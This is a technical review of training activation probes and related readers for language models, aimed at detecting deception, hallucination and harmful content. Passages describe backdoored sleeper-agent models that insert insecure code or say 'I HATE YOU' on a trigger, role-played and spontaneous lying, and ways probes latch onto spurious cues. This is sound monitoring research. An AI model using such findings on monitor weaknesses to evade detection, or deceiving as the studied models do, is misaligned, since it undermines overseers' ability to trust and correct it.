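Natarajan and colleagues suggest that these probes detect an intention to deceive, because the statement itself is the same in both classes. But the instruction remains in the model's context, so the probe could learn to detect the instruction's effects without detecting intention. One of their examples points to this problem. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even if that means leaving things out, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the answer went against the role.

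Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used role-play for a more systematic test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had language models answer factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama-3.3-70B, the contrasting-instructions probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But in this data, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the ordinary prompt, so the label can be predicted from the prompt alone. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the persona prompt, AUROC fell to 0.438.

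People can disagree about whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count its claims as lies because they contradict what the model says by default. By that standard, the probe does badly, with an AUROC of 0.862. Someone who regards the claims as acting would not want the probe to flag them, and the same AUROC means that it raises false alarms.

Training examples with a concrete reason to lie worked better. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a probe on short scenarios in which a character has an incentive either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. Its AUROC on the persona answers was 0.941 with different prompts and 0.819 with the same prompt. Its AUROC still fell when the prompt no longer revealed the label, but much less than that of the probe trained on bare instructions.

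### Training on a single question

A generated contrast can be as small as two texts. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that the company had trained to misbehave on a cue. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

To make a probe, the researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model twice, once followed by "no" and once by "yes", and subtracted the second activation from the first. Neither text mentions years or code. They then applied the probe to the last token of new prompts, before the model had written anything. It separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, worked equally well,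 as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude.

Two examples would be far too few for most of the concepts in earlier sections, so the researchers looked for an explanation. They found no difference when they applied the same method to a model without the special training. Questions with no clear answer mostly produced poor probes, but questions unrelated to misbehaviour worked almost as well as the original ones if one answer was plainly false, with AUROCs of up to 0.987. Even the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953.

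This last result suggests that the two types of prompt were extremely far apart. In the two-cluster calculation with 4,096 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions would reach an AUROC of 0.953 only if the centres were almost 50 standard deviations apart, compared with 4 in the earlier example. This is only a rough guide, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others. But the researchers also found that the largest source of variation among coding prompts in the middle layers was whether they would trigger bad code.

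Their own main objection is that they may have created this large difference by training the model to behave in two sharply distinct ways depending on a simple cue. A model that became deceptive without such training might have no comparable signal, in which case a probe trained on two examples would probably fail. On the persona answers of von Klinski and colleagues, a probe made from the same question had an AUROC of 0.549. That test concerns false statements rather than hidden misbehaviour, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it shows that a probe made from this question doesn't detect lies in general. The sleeper-agent experiment is good evidence that a probe needs very little data to find a strong signal, but it does little to show that real deception produces one.

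### The off-policy problem

In the contrasting-instructions method, the researcher inserts the model's reply, so the text is off-policy. The researcher therefore doesn't have to find cases where the model lies on its own. But a probe trained on this text may learn to detect when the model is processing words it would not have written, instead of detecting deception.

Activations carry information about who wrote a text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five assistants answer the same 20 prompts, then ran every answer through every model. Each model was more certain about the next token when processing its own answers than when processing another model's. The effect was strongest in models of about 70 billion parameters, and almost absent in those of about 2 billion and in a base model. The researchers traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how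 unexpected the latest token was. Some models can also report that a passage isn't their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of inserted passages that contradicted its preferences, with no false alarms.

The problem is worst when each class has a different author, as when a developer inserts handwritten harmful replies into conversations and uses the model's own replies as the harmless class. A probe can then separate the classes by how likely the text is under the model. Such a probe would miss harmful replies that the model generates itself, because those are likely too. Inserting the replies in both classes removes this cue only if the two sets are about equally likely. True statements are usually more likely under an assistant model than false ones, so a probe meant to detect truth may still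 be measuring likelihood.

Von Klinski and colleagues tried to break this link by adding training data built from simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. In a third of the examples, the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. The researchers then inserted both answers and labelled them by whether they were true. After this prompt, the false answer was more than 99 times as likely as the true one, so the true answer was both less likely and contrary to the instruction. A probe trained on this mixture had an AUROC of 0.980 on the persona answers, and 0.976 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

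All of this training text was off-policy, so the results suggest that inserted text can work well if its likelihood doesn't reveal the label. But von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove the same cues that their tests were meant to expose. They warn that the probe may fail when other misleading cues are present.

### Adding a few on-policy examples

Another approach is to start with inserted (off-policy) examples and add real ones as they appear. A small experiment with Qwen2.5-7B tested this on an artificial misbehaviour. The system prompt told the model to answer trivia questions normally, but to end its answer with "I HATE YOU" if the question contained a certain string. To make the inserted examples, the experimenter took normal answers to questions without the string and added the phrase by hand. The training set had 626 examples, half normal and half misbehaviour,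 and the experimenter replaced up to 30 of the inserted examples with real ones.

A probe that averaged activations over the whole answer performed perfectly without training on any real examples, since it only had to detect the phrase. Inserted examples made the probe worse overall when it used only the first five tokens of the answer. At one layer, a probe trained on five real examples of misbehaviour and five normal answers did better than one trained on the same five real examples, 308 inserted ones and 313 normal answers.

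The design of that comparison almost guarantees a result against off-policy data, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. A phrase added at the end can't affect activations over the first five tokens, so over those tokens the examples with the added phrase are normal answers with the wrong label.

A second, more informative version used Qwen2.5-14B, which had to answer wrongly when the string appeared. The inserted examples were wrong answers that the model had written under another prompt. Last-layer activations, averaged over the whole answer, again gave perfect detection without real examples. Where detection was imperfect, adding a few real examples improved it modestly. But every real example had the special string in its prompt, so the probe may have improved by learning to detect the string's effect on the activations instead of the decision to answer wrongly.

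### Generating the situation instead of the reply

A developer can also avoid inserted replies by generating only the situation and letting the model respond. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, did this with Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-5 mini wrote scenarios that gave Llama a fact and a reason to hide it, without telling it to deceive. Llama replied, and GPT-4.1 mini judged which replies were deceptive. For comparison, Luikham collected replies that Llama wrote after explicit instructions to be honest or deceptive.

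A probe trained on the spontaneous replies had an AUROC of 0.999 on the instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed replies had an AUROC of 0.918 on the spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous replies. When the classifier also had to tell invention from omission, training on instructed deception let it correctly identify only 16% of spontaneous inventions, compared with 93% when it was trained on spontaneous deception.

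All these replies were on-policy, so inserted text can't explain the gap. Instructed deception seems to be easier to detect and to lack some of what a probe needs to learn to detect spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it has to learn something more general. The study covers only one model, and the scenarios may not be realistic. The method also depends on the model deceiving spontaneously. Llama rarely made things up without being told to, so a developer may have to generate many situations to collect enough examples.

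### Using the same data for another model

A developer can reuse labelled texts when switching to a new model, because the labels do not depend on the model. For example, a message about a chemical plant dumping waste has the same stakes whichever model processes it. However, the developer has to run the texts through the new model, store its activations, choose a layer again and fit a new probe. A probe trained on Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, cannot take activations from Llama-3.3-70B, which have 8,192. Even when two models have activations of the same size, the same coordinate generally represents different things in each.

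McKenzie and colleagues reused the data they had generated for Llama-3.3-70B to train probes on two other models. The mean AUROC on real conversations was 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.916 on the original model. The data had to be generated and labelled only once, and training a probe on stored activations took at most two hours on a single GPU.

Labels for deception carry over less reliably, because a false statement is a lie only if the model has the correct answer. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore sampled five ordinary answers to each question and discarded questions on which the model's answers disagreed with the facts. A developer has to repeat such a check for each new model. Replies that Llama wrote are also off-policy for Gemma, so a dataset of Llama's spontaneous lies becomes a dataset of inserted lies when the developer uses it for Gemma. To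 keep the data on-policy, the developer can reuse the situations but has to collect and label new replies.

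## Training probes on prompts without labels

For some statements, nobody can supply a reliable label. A reviewer may be unable to tell whether a long proof is correct or whether a program has a hidden security hole. Labels can also be systematically wrong. If the labelers share a common misconception, a probe trained on their labels will learn to score it as true. When the labelers are right, labeling by truth and labeling by common belief give the same results, so the training data can't separate the two.

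Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to avoid both problems by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, whatever anyone believes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that satisfies this constraint.

### How contrast-consistent search works

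Given a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, runs both texts through the model, and stores the last token's activation from each. One text is true and the other is false, but the researcher does not record which is true.

The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that gave 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text would give consistent outputs, but it would be useless. The researcher therefore subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, then does the same for the "No" texts.

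A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the second term, the confidence term, penalises a pair unless at least one probability is close to 0.

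| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first pair of outputs is good, but the second is bad because it rates both "Yes" and "No" as probably true. The trained probe answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For the first pair this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is yes.

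The last row gives the opposite answer with the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the CCS direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test set and reported the better one. This uses labels, but the advantage is small. With 400 test questions, tossing a coin would average 52% under that rule instead of 50%. A developer could also choose the reading with a few labelled questions. If a probe is right 71% of the time, a majority vote over 11 labelled questions picks the correct reading in about 93% of cases. In principle, no labels are needed. If the probe puts statements A and B in different groups, one of them must be false, so the group that contains "A and B" is the false one.

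### Accuracy and the number of pairs

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' direct answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made each model choose both answers equally often. Logistic regression trained on labels was right 83.7% of the time.

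Hoping to show that CCS works when a model's output is false, they also put absurd questions and answers before each prompt, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, adding correct answers had much the same effect, so the false answers may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate them.

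CCS often worked well with a small number of training pairs, and sometimes with just one, though this varied a lot between datasets. Burns and colleagues trained it on one pair, then two, four and so on, averaging over 32 random samples of each size, and found that accuracy improved with more pairs. The test somewhat favored CCS, because for each dataset they trained on the prompt wording that gave the most accurate direct answers, and choosing that wording requires labels.

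### The main direction of variation

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same accuracy as CCS. The researcher subtracts each centred "No" activation from its "Yes" partner, so whatever the two texts share, such as their topic, largely cancels. If the model represents truth along a direction v, the difference points along +v when the answer is yes and along −v when it is no. The differences therefore spread out along v, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues applied PCA to the differences, classified each question by the sign of its difference along the resulting direction, and got 70.1% right, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

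Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, offer an explanation for the similar results. They trained CCS on Llama-2-7b with each term of the loss removed in turn. On statements about cities, accuracy was 99% with both terms, 98% with only the confidence term and 70% with only the consistency term. A linear probe can produce confident outputs by using a direction in which activations vary widely, so the confidence term makes CCS favour the main directions of variation. The consistency term, which expresses the logical idea behind the method, contributes much less on these datasets.

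Schouten and Bloem argue that the sum of the two scores in a pair should be small compared with how widely activations vary along the direction. Otherwise, a direction along which activations don't vary would look perfectly consistent. This version has an exact solution, while the result of CCS can depend on its random starting weights. On a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other, the accuracy of CCS averaged 71% over 30 random starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The exact solution removes this variation and is about as accurate as CCS.

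Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, use a version that doesn't need opposite answers to the same question. They put each text into a template about the concept, such as "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", and read the activation at the last token. They then pair the texts at random, subtract the activations in each pair, scale the differences to equal length and take their main direction. If true and false answers are equally common, about half of the pairs will contain one of each, which is often enough for the main direction to track truth.

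Between 5 and 128 pairs of unlabeled prompts are typically enough to find a direction. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, directions from three small sets of examples averaged 57–61% accuracy across three Llama-2 chat models, compared with 32% for picking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Zou and colleagues used labels only to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

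They also report 82% for this method on six datasets where CCS had scored 69%. But they took the CCS scores from Burns and colleagues and tested their own method with their own prompt templates, so some of the gap may come from the prompts.

### Features other than truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Choose any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the feature, and the reverse for all others. The outputs always sum to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. A second proof covers probes with less extreme outputs. For any such probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss. (This proof uses a corrected confidence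 term that treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike.)

The proofs show that other solutions exist, but not that training will reach them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). PCA and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts by the added word instead.

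This is surprising because both texts in a pair end in the same word, so its effect should cancel in the difference between their activations. The activations must also contain a combination of the word and the answer, such as "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed", which changes sign between the two texts.

In a more realistic prompt, Farquhar and colleagues included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive," chosen at random for each review. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. The researchers note that the probes may not represent her beliefs, since a probe could succeed by detecting only whether her word matches the final answer. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected, and the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

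In a third experiment, the task was to name the topic of a text. The prompt described Alice as avoiding the answer "company" because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't include her opinion on the text's topic. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although all the probes had the same training data and differed only in their random starting weights. PCA mostly gave the right answer.

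Farquhar and colleagues say that logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments. This is weak evidence, because they measured its accuracy on its own training data. The evidence that the label-free methods fail is much stronger. They expect future label-free methods to have similar trouble, because a model has to keep track of what many kinds of people believe in order to predict text, and a character's beliefs can be as logically consistent as the model's own knowledge.

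### Whether more unlabelled data would help

More pairs can remove solutions that exist only by chance. If activations have 4,096 dimensions and a researcher has 600 pairs, or 1,200 activations, a linear probe can fit almost any division of the questions into "yes" and "no" with a loss close to zero, as with the coin-toss labels earlier. By Cover's theorem, the probe can no longer fit most arbitrary divisions at roughly 4,100 pairs, so the remaining solutions are features that the activations really contain.

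The main-direction method has a similar problem with small samples. Zou and colleagues warn that a few runs may do much worse than average because the randomly chosen texts happen to differ in some superficial way. A larger sample makes this less likely.

More data of the same kind can't help when the irrelevant feature is present in all of it. Suppose truth shifts the difference between two activations by +3 or −3 along one direction, and Alice's opinion shifts it by +5 or −5 along another. The variances are 9 and 25, so PCA picks the direction for Alice's opinion. Collecting a million pairs would make the estimates of these variances more precise, so PCA would pick that direction more reliably.

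Burns and colleagues' results also suggest that the number of pairs was not the main limit on accuracy. Training CCS on all ten datasets together raised average accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, to 71.5%. Training with labels on the original examples gave accuracy 12.5 points higher than CCS.

A different set of prompts may help more than a larger one. If the prompts leave out Alice's opinion or always give the same one, it can't be the main source of variation. But researchers can only remove a distracting feature if they know about it. The wording of the prompts also affects the result in ways that are hard to predict. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues got better accuracy from Chinchilla when they added an instruction to interpret each question literally, but they had no principled reason to prefer that prompt before seeing the scores.

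### Labels computed from the model's own answers

Another way to avoid human labels is to compute labels from the model's behaviour. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) does this to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers that a model makes up. The method assumes that a model's answers to the same question vary more when it is hallucinating.

For each training question, the researchers sample ten answers from the model. A second language model groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. If sₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

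H = −Σ sₖ log sₖ

If all ten answers mean "Paris", H is 0. If six mean "Paris", three "Rome" and one "Naples", H is about 0.90, using natural logarithms. Ten different answers give the maximum of about 2.30. Kossen and colleagues choose a cutoff that divides the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, so that the entropies within each group are as close together as possible. They then train logistic regression to predict the group from a single activation. The trained probe needs one answer instead of ten. It also works on the activation at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer, though slightly less accurately.

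The label records whether the model's answers agree in meaning, so it is a wrong label for truth whenever the model makes the same mistake every time. If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the entropy H is 0 and the probe learns to treat the answer as reliable. Conversely, a request to name any French city has many correct answers, so it could have high entropy even if the model is always right. Labels can also be wrong because the model that groups the answers makes mistakes.

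Probes can also learn shortcuts for predicting these labels. Yes-or-no questions tend to have low entropy because their answers can have few different meanings. Many of the questions in BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, are yes-or-no questions, and probes on Llama-2-7B predicted entropy there very well even from early layers. Kossen and colleagues think these probes were largely recognising the type of question.

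To check that the probes respond to uncertainty, researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer along with each question from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy also fell, although its training data had no such passages.

Kossen and colleagues compared these entropy probes with probes trained on whether each answer was correct. On questions from the training datasets, the two detected wrong answers about equally well, with average AUROC differences of 0.03 or less. On other datasets, the entropy probes did better by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model and the length of the answers. One possible reason is that uncertainty is a property of the model, while a probe trained on correctness may learn which topics in one dataset the model does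 badly on. Sampling ten answers for every new question still worked better than either probe.

This method needs no answer key, so a developer can keep adding unlabelled questions as far as the sampling budget allows. Kossen and colleagues expect this to improve the probe. The extra questions would make it better at predicting entropy, but would not help it detect errors that the model makes consistently.

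### Comparisons with labelled probes

The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* compared eight ways of fitting truth probes, four with labels and four without. The author trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, each with 400 questions from one of 18 datasets, and tested them on the other datasets. Labelled methods did slightly better on average. The probe that generalised best, a labelled difference of means, averaged 92.8% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on each test dataset.

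Scoring probes by their share of the best probe's accuracy makes weak probes look good. If the best probe on a two-choice dataset is right 62.5% of the time, random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, scores 80%. The small gap between labelled and label-free methods on this measure may therefore understate the difference in accuracy.

Newer label-free methods can do much better than CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for a set of logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. On TruthfulQA, it reached 90.9% accuracy, while CCS reached 63.0% even with the best choice of layer and sign. On solutions to school mathematics problems, it reached 77.0% and CCS reached 67.0%. These results show that CCS missed much of what can be elicited from the model without labels, but not that label-free probes have improved,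 because the newer method uses the model's predictions instead of a probe's direction.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free methods on data with some of the difficulties a developer might face. They also trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would work on harder tasks. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

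In one test, the methods had to identify correct solutions to mathematics problems. When the prompt included a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The size of the drop seems to depend on how strongly the model represents the distracting feature. For political statements, nearly all the methods predicted political leaning better than truth, even when the prompt asked about truth.

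A shortage of correct or incorrect claims causes a different problem. If every claim in the training data is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false. Subtracting each group's average to remove the effect of the words should therefore also remove the effect of truth. CCS and PCA performed much worse when trained on only correct mathematics solutions. Oddly, training on only incorrect solutions worked as well as training on balanced data, or better.

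Canavan and colleagues also tried to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe, as a developer's logs might be. The number-comparison probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. No other method exceeded 0.75. But on the 8-billion-parameter model, the same probe reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 if half of its training examples were malicious. Training on labelled examples of an easy task can therefore work better than training on unlabelled examples of the target task, but not on every model.

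The methods were also overconfident. When the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, every method without labels for the task gave similarly confident scores to both. Combining many label-free probes, or training one probe on both the CCS loss and the labelled number comparisons, helped only in some tests.

These comparisons use hundreds of labels from the task itself or labels from an easier one, so they don't show how few labels it would take to beat CCS. On a single kind of conversation, Checkervarty's probes made half of their improvement with 7 to 17 labelled examples. If people can reliably label a few dozen examples of the right kind, a labelled probe is probably the better choice. Label-free methods are most attractive when people can't do this, but the developer then also has no answers to check whether a probe has learned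 Alice's opinion. Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend first testing such methods on tasks that have known answers and the same difficulties as the intended use.

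## Using general text to train probes and other readers of activations

Unlike the unlabeled prompts in the previous section, general text doesn't have to be chosen for the task, and developers can collect an almost unlimited amount of it. Researchers use it to train tools without labels for any particular concept, then apply those tools to the concept they care about.

### Labels from the next token

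Every token in a text except the last is followed by another token, which can serve as a label for the model's prediction. A web page of 1,000 tokens therefore provides 999 labelled examples.

In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, which uses general text in a similar way. A language model converts a token's final activation into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can apply the same conversion to an activation from an earlier layer to see roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. This works poorly in some models, because earlier layers don't represent predictions in quite the form the conversion requires. The tuned lens corrects for this by first replacing the activation x with Ax + b, where each layer has its own A and b. Training adjusts A and b until the resulting probabilities are close to the whole model's, so the labels are the model's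 own final predictions. With activations of 4,096 numbers, A has almost 17 million weights, which can be determined from general text but not from a few hundred labelled prompts.

A forum post, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, describes a smaller experiment on Llama-3.2-1B. The author used least squares to fit a linear map from the activation over a token to the score the model had given that token one position earlier. For example, in "The city of Baghdad is in China", the model presumably gives "Iraq" a high score and "China" a low one after "in", and the map has to recover that low score from the activation over "China". The map explained more than 60% of the variation in the scores in the second half of the layers, except the last.

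The token's identity could explain some of this, since common words tend to get higher scores than rare ones. But the first layers also contain the token's identity, so it can't explain why later layers did better. The result also fits Asvin G. and Lindsey's finding of an internal signal for how unexpected the latest token was.

Such a map measures how expected a word was, which is only loosely related to most concepts a developer wants to detect. "China" is unexpected in our sentence because it is false, but an obscure true ending would also be unexpected. Von Klinski and colleagues designed their training data for lie detectors so that how expected the words were would not reveal the label.

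### Features from a sparse autoencoder

General text can also be used to train a sparse autoencoder, whose features can serve as new inputs for a probe. The autoencoder turns an activation x into features, f = g(Wx + c), where g sets small values to zero, and then reconstructs the activation as x̂ = Vf + e. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping the number of non-zero features small, and it requires no labels. One of the public sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-9b has about 131,000 features, of which about 114 are active for a typical token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of living rooms.

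In the two-cluster calculation, noise added up over all the dimensions of an activation. A probe that reads 16 well-chosen features has only 16 weights to fit, whereas a probe on Gemma-2-9b's activations has 3,584. If the autoencoder had already learned the right features from general text, a developer might need only a few labels to train the probe.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 classification datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and the names of basketball players. For each dataset, they fitted logistic regression to the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average values at the last token differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five methods that used the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation,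 a nearest-neighbour method, decision trees and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues considered a developer who tries several probing methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They measured how the developer's AUROC on test data changed when autoencoder probes were added to the methods, because comparing the best of many autoencoder probes with a single ordinary probe would have favoured the autoencoders. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the developer would have picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Adding a method can lower test performance because a method sometimes does best on validation data by luck.

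They then made the data worse in four ways. Validation data predict test performance poorly when their labels are wrong or the test texts are of a different kind, so for those two conditions they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

| Problem with the training data | Range tested | Effect of using autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
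| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of labels flipped | No average gain |
| Different test texts | 8 datasets, some translated or with altered names | Often worse |

In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. They also had OpenAI's o1 model rank the top eight features for relevance, then removed those that seemed unrelated to the task. This raised AUROC by 0.024 for living rooms and 0.052 for a task on matching questions to answers, much less than the new texts had lowered it, because the relevant features did not carry over either.

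The results contradicted a 2024 report by Trenton Bricken and colleagues in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which found that classifiers on autoencoder features could compete with classifiers on raw activations at detecting harmful prompts about bioweapons. Bricken and colleagues had used each feature's highest value over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, autoencoder probes beat last-token probes on raw activations on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% when both read only the last token. This fell to 8.7% once the comparison included attention probes on raw activations, which also read multiple tokens, so most of the apparent advantage came from reading more tokens.

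A feature learned without labels can't inherit errors from them, but this didn't improve overall accuracy in one test where many labels appeared to be wrong. In a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Scored against the majority vote, a single feature did better on those sentences than a probe on 128 features, which did better than logistic regression on raw activations. Over the whole test set, however, all three had about the same accuracy. The single feature must therefore have done worse on the other 75%, which means it agreed less with the original labels on both groups of sentences.

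The developer still needs labels to choose the features, and an autoencoder's reconstruction loses part of the activation. Activations may also already vary mostly along a few directions, in which case going from thousands of coordinates to 128 features removes less noise than one would expect from the drop in size. Better autoencoders could improve the results, but across eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, the upward trend was slight and not statistically significant.

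### Single neurons as detectors

A developer can use the language model's own neurons instead of an autoencoder. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from a token's activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. To learn what a neuron responds to, a researcher can run a large collection of general text through the model and list the passages on which the neuron is most active.

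*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, using the passages that activate them, automated descriptions of those passages, and each neuron's effect on the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar texts, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

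Passages alone can give a misleading picture of a neuron. In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

Although the training uses no labels, a developer still needs some labelled texts to find out whether a neuron works. Checkervarty's probes needed so few examples of a single kind that even a small test set might be enough to train a competing probe. Neurons look most useful as a first detector, before anyone has collected examples.

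### Activation oracles

A probe predicts only the property labeled in its training data. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer many questions about another model's activations, so a developer can ask it about a new concept without further training.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles from copies of the models they wanted to study. A prompt for the oracle contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the studied model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

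h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle then writes its answer as text. Its training set had about a million examples from three sources. One consisted of questions about conversations in which hidden instructions told the assistant how to behave, for example like a pirate. Another consisted of seven labelled classification datasets converted into yes-or-no questions.

The remaining examples came from general text, half web-like text and half conversations. The researchers took activations over 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and trained the oracle to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. This task needs no labelling, so examples are practically unlimited.

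To separate the effects of variety and quantity, Karvonen and colleagues trained three oracles on Qwen3-8B. The first had 400,000 examples of questions and classification. The second also had 400,000 examples, but 60% were the prediction task on general text and only 160,000 were questions and classification. It did better than the first on most tests. The third had the full million examples and did best overall, but it had more of every kind, so its lead over the second doesn't show whether adding general text alone would help.

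Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9b that hinted at a secret word, such as "moon", but never stated it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any model with a secret. Transluce, a nonprofit research organisation, examined the question of size in *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models* (August 2026).

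An oracle can also succeed using only information that a developer could find in the text. Training on nearby tokens teaches it to reconstruct the passage around an activation, and it can then answer from that passage as any reader would. Researchers call this text inversion, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes of the public Qwen3 oracles to it. On safety tasks unlike their training data, these oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently fabricated information when asked for details.

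Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food or sport. Text inversion, or reconstructing the sentence from the activations, doesn't help here because the sentence doesn't contain the answer. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training set. The oracles therefore extracted some facts that were not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong.

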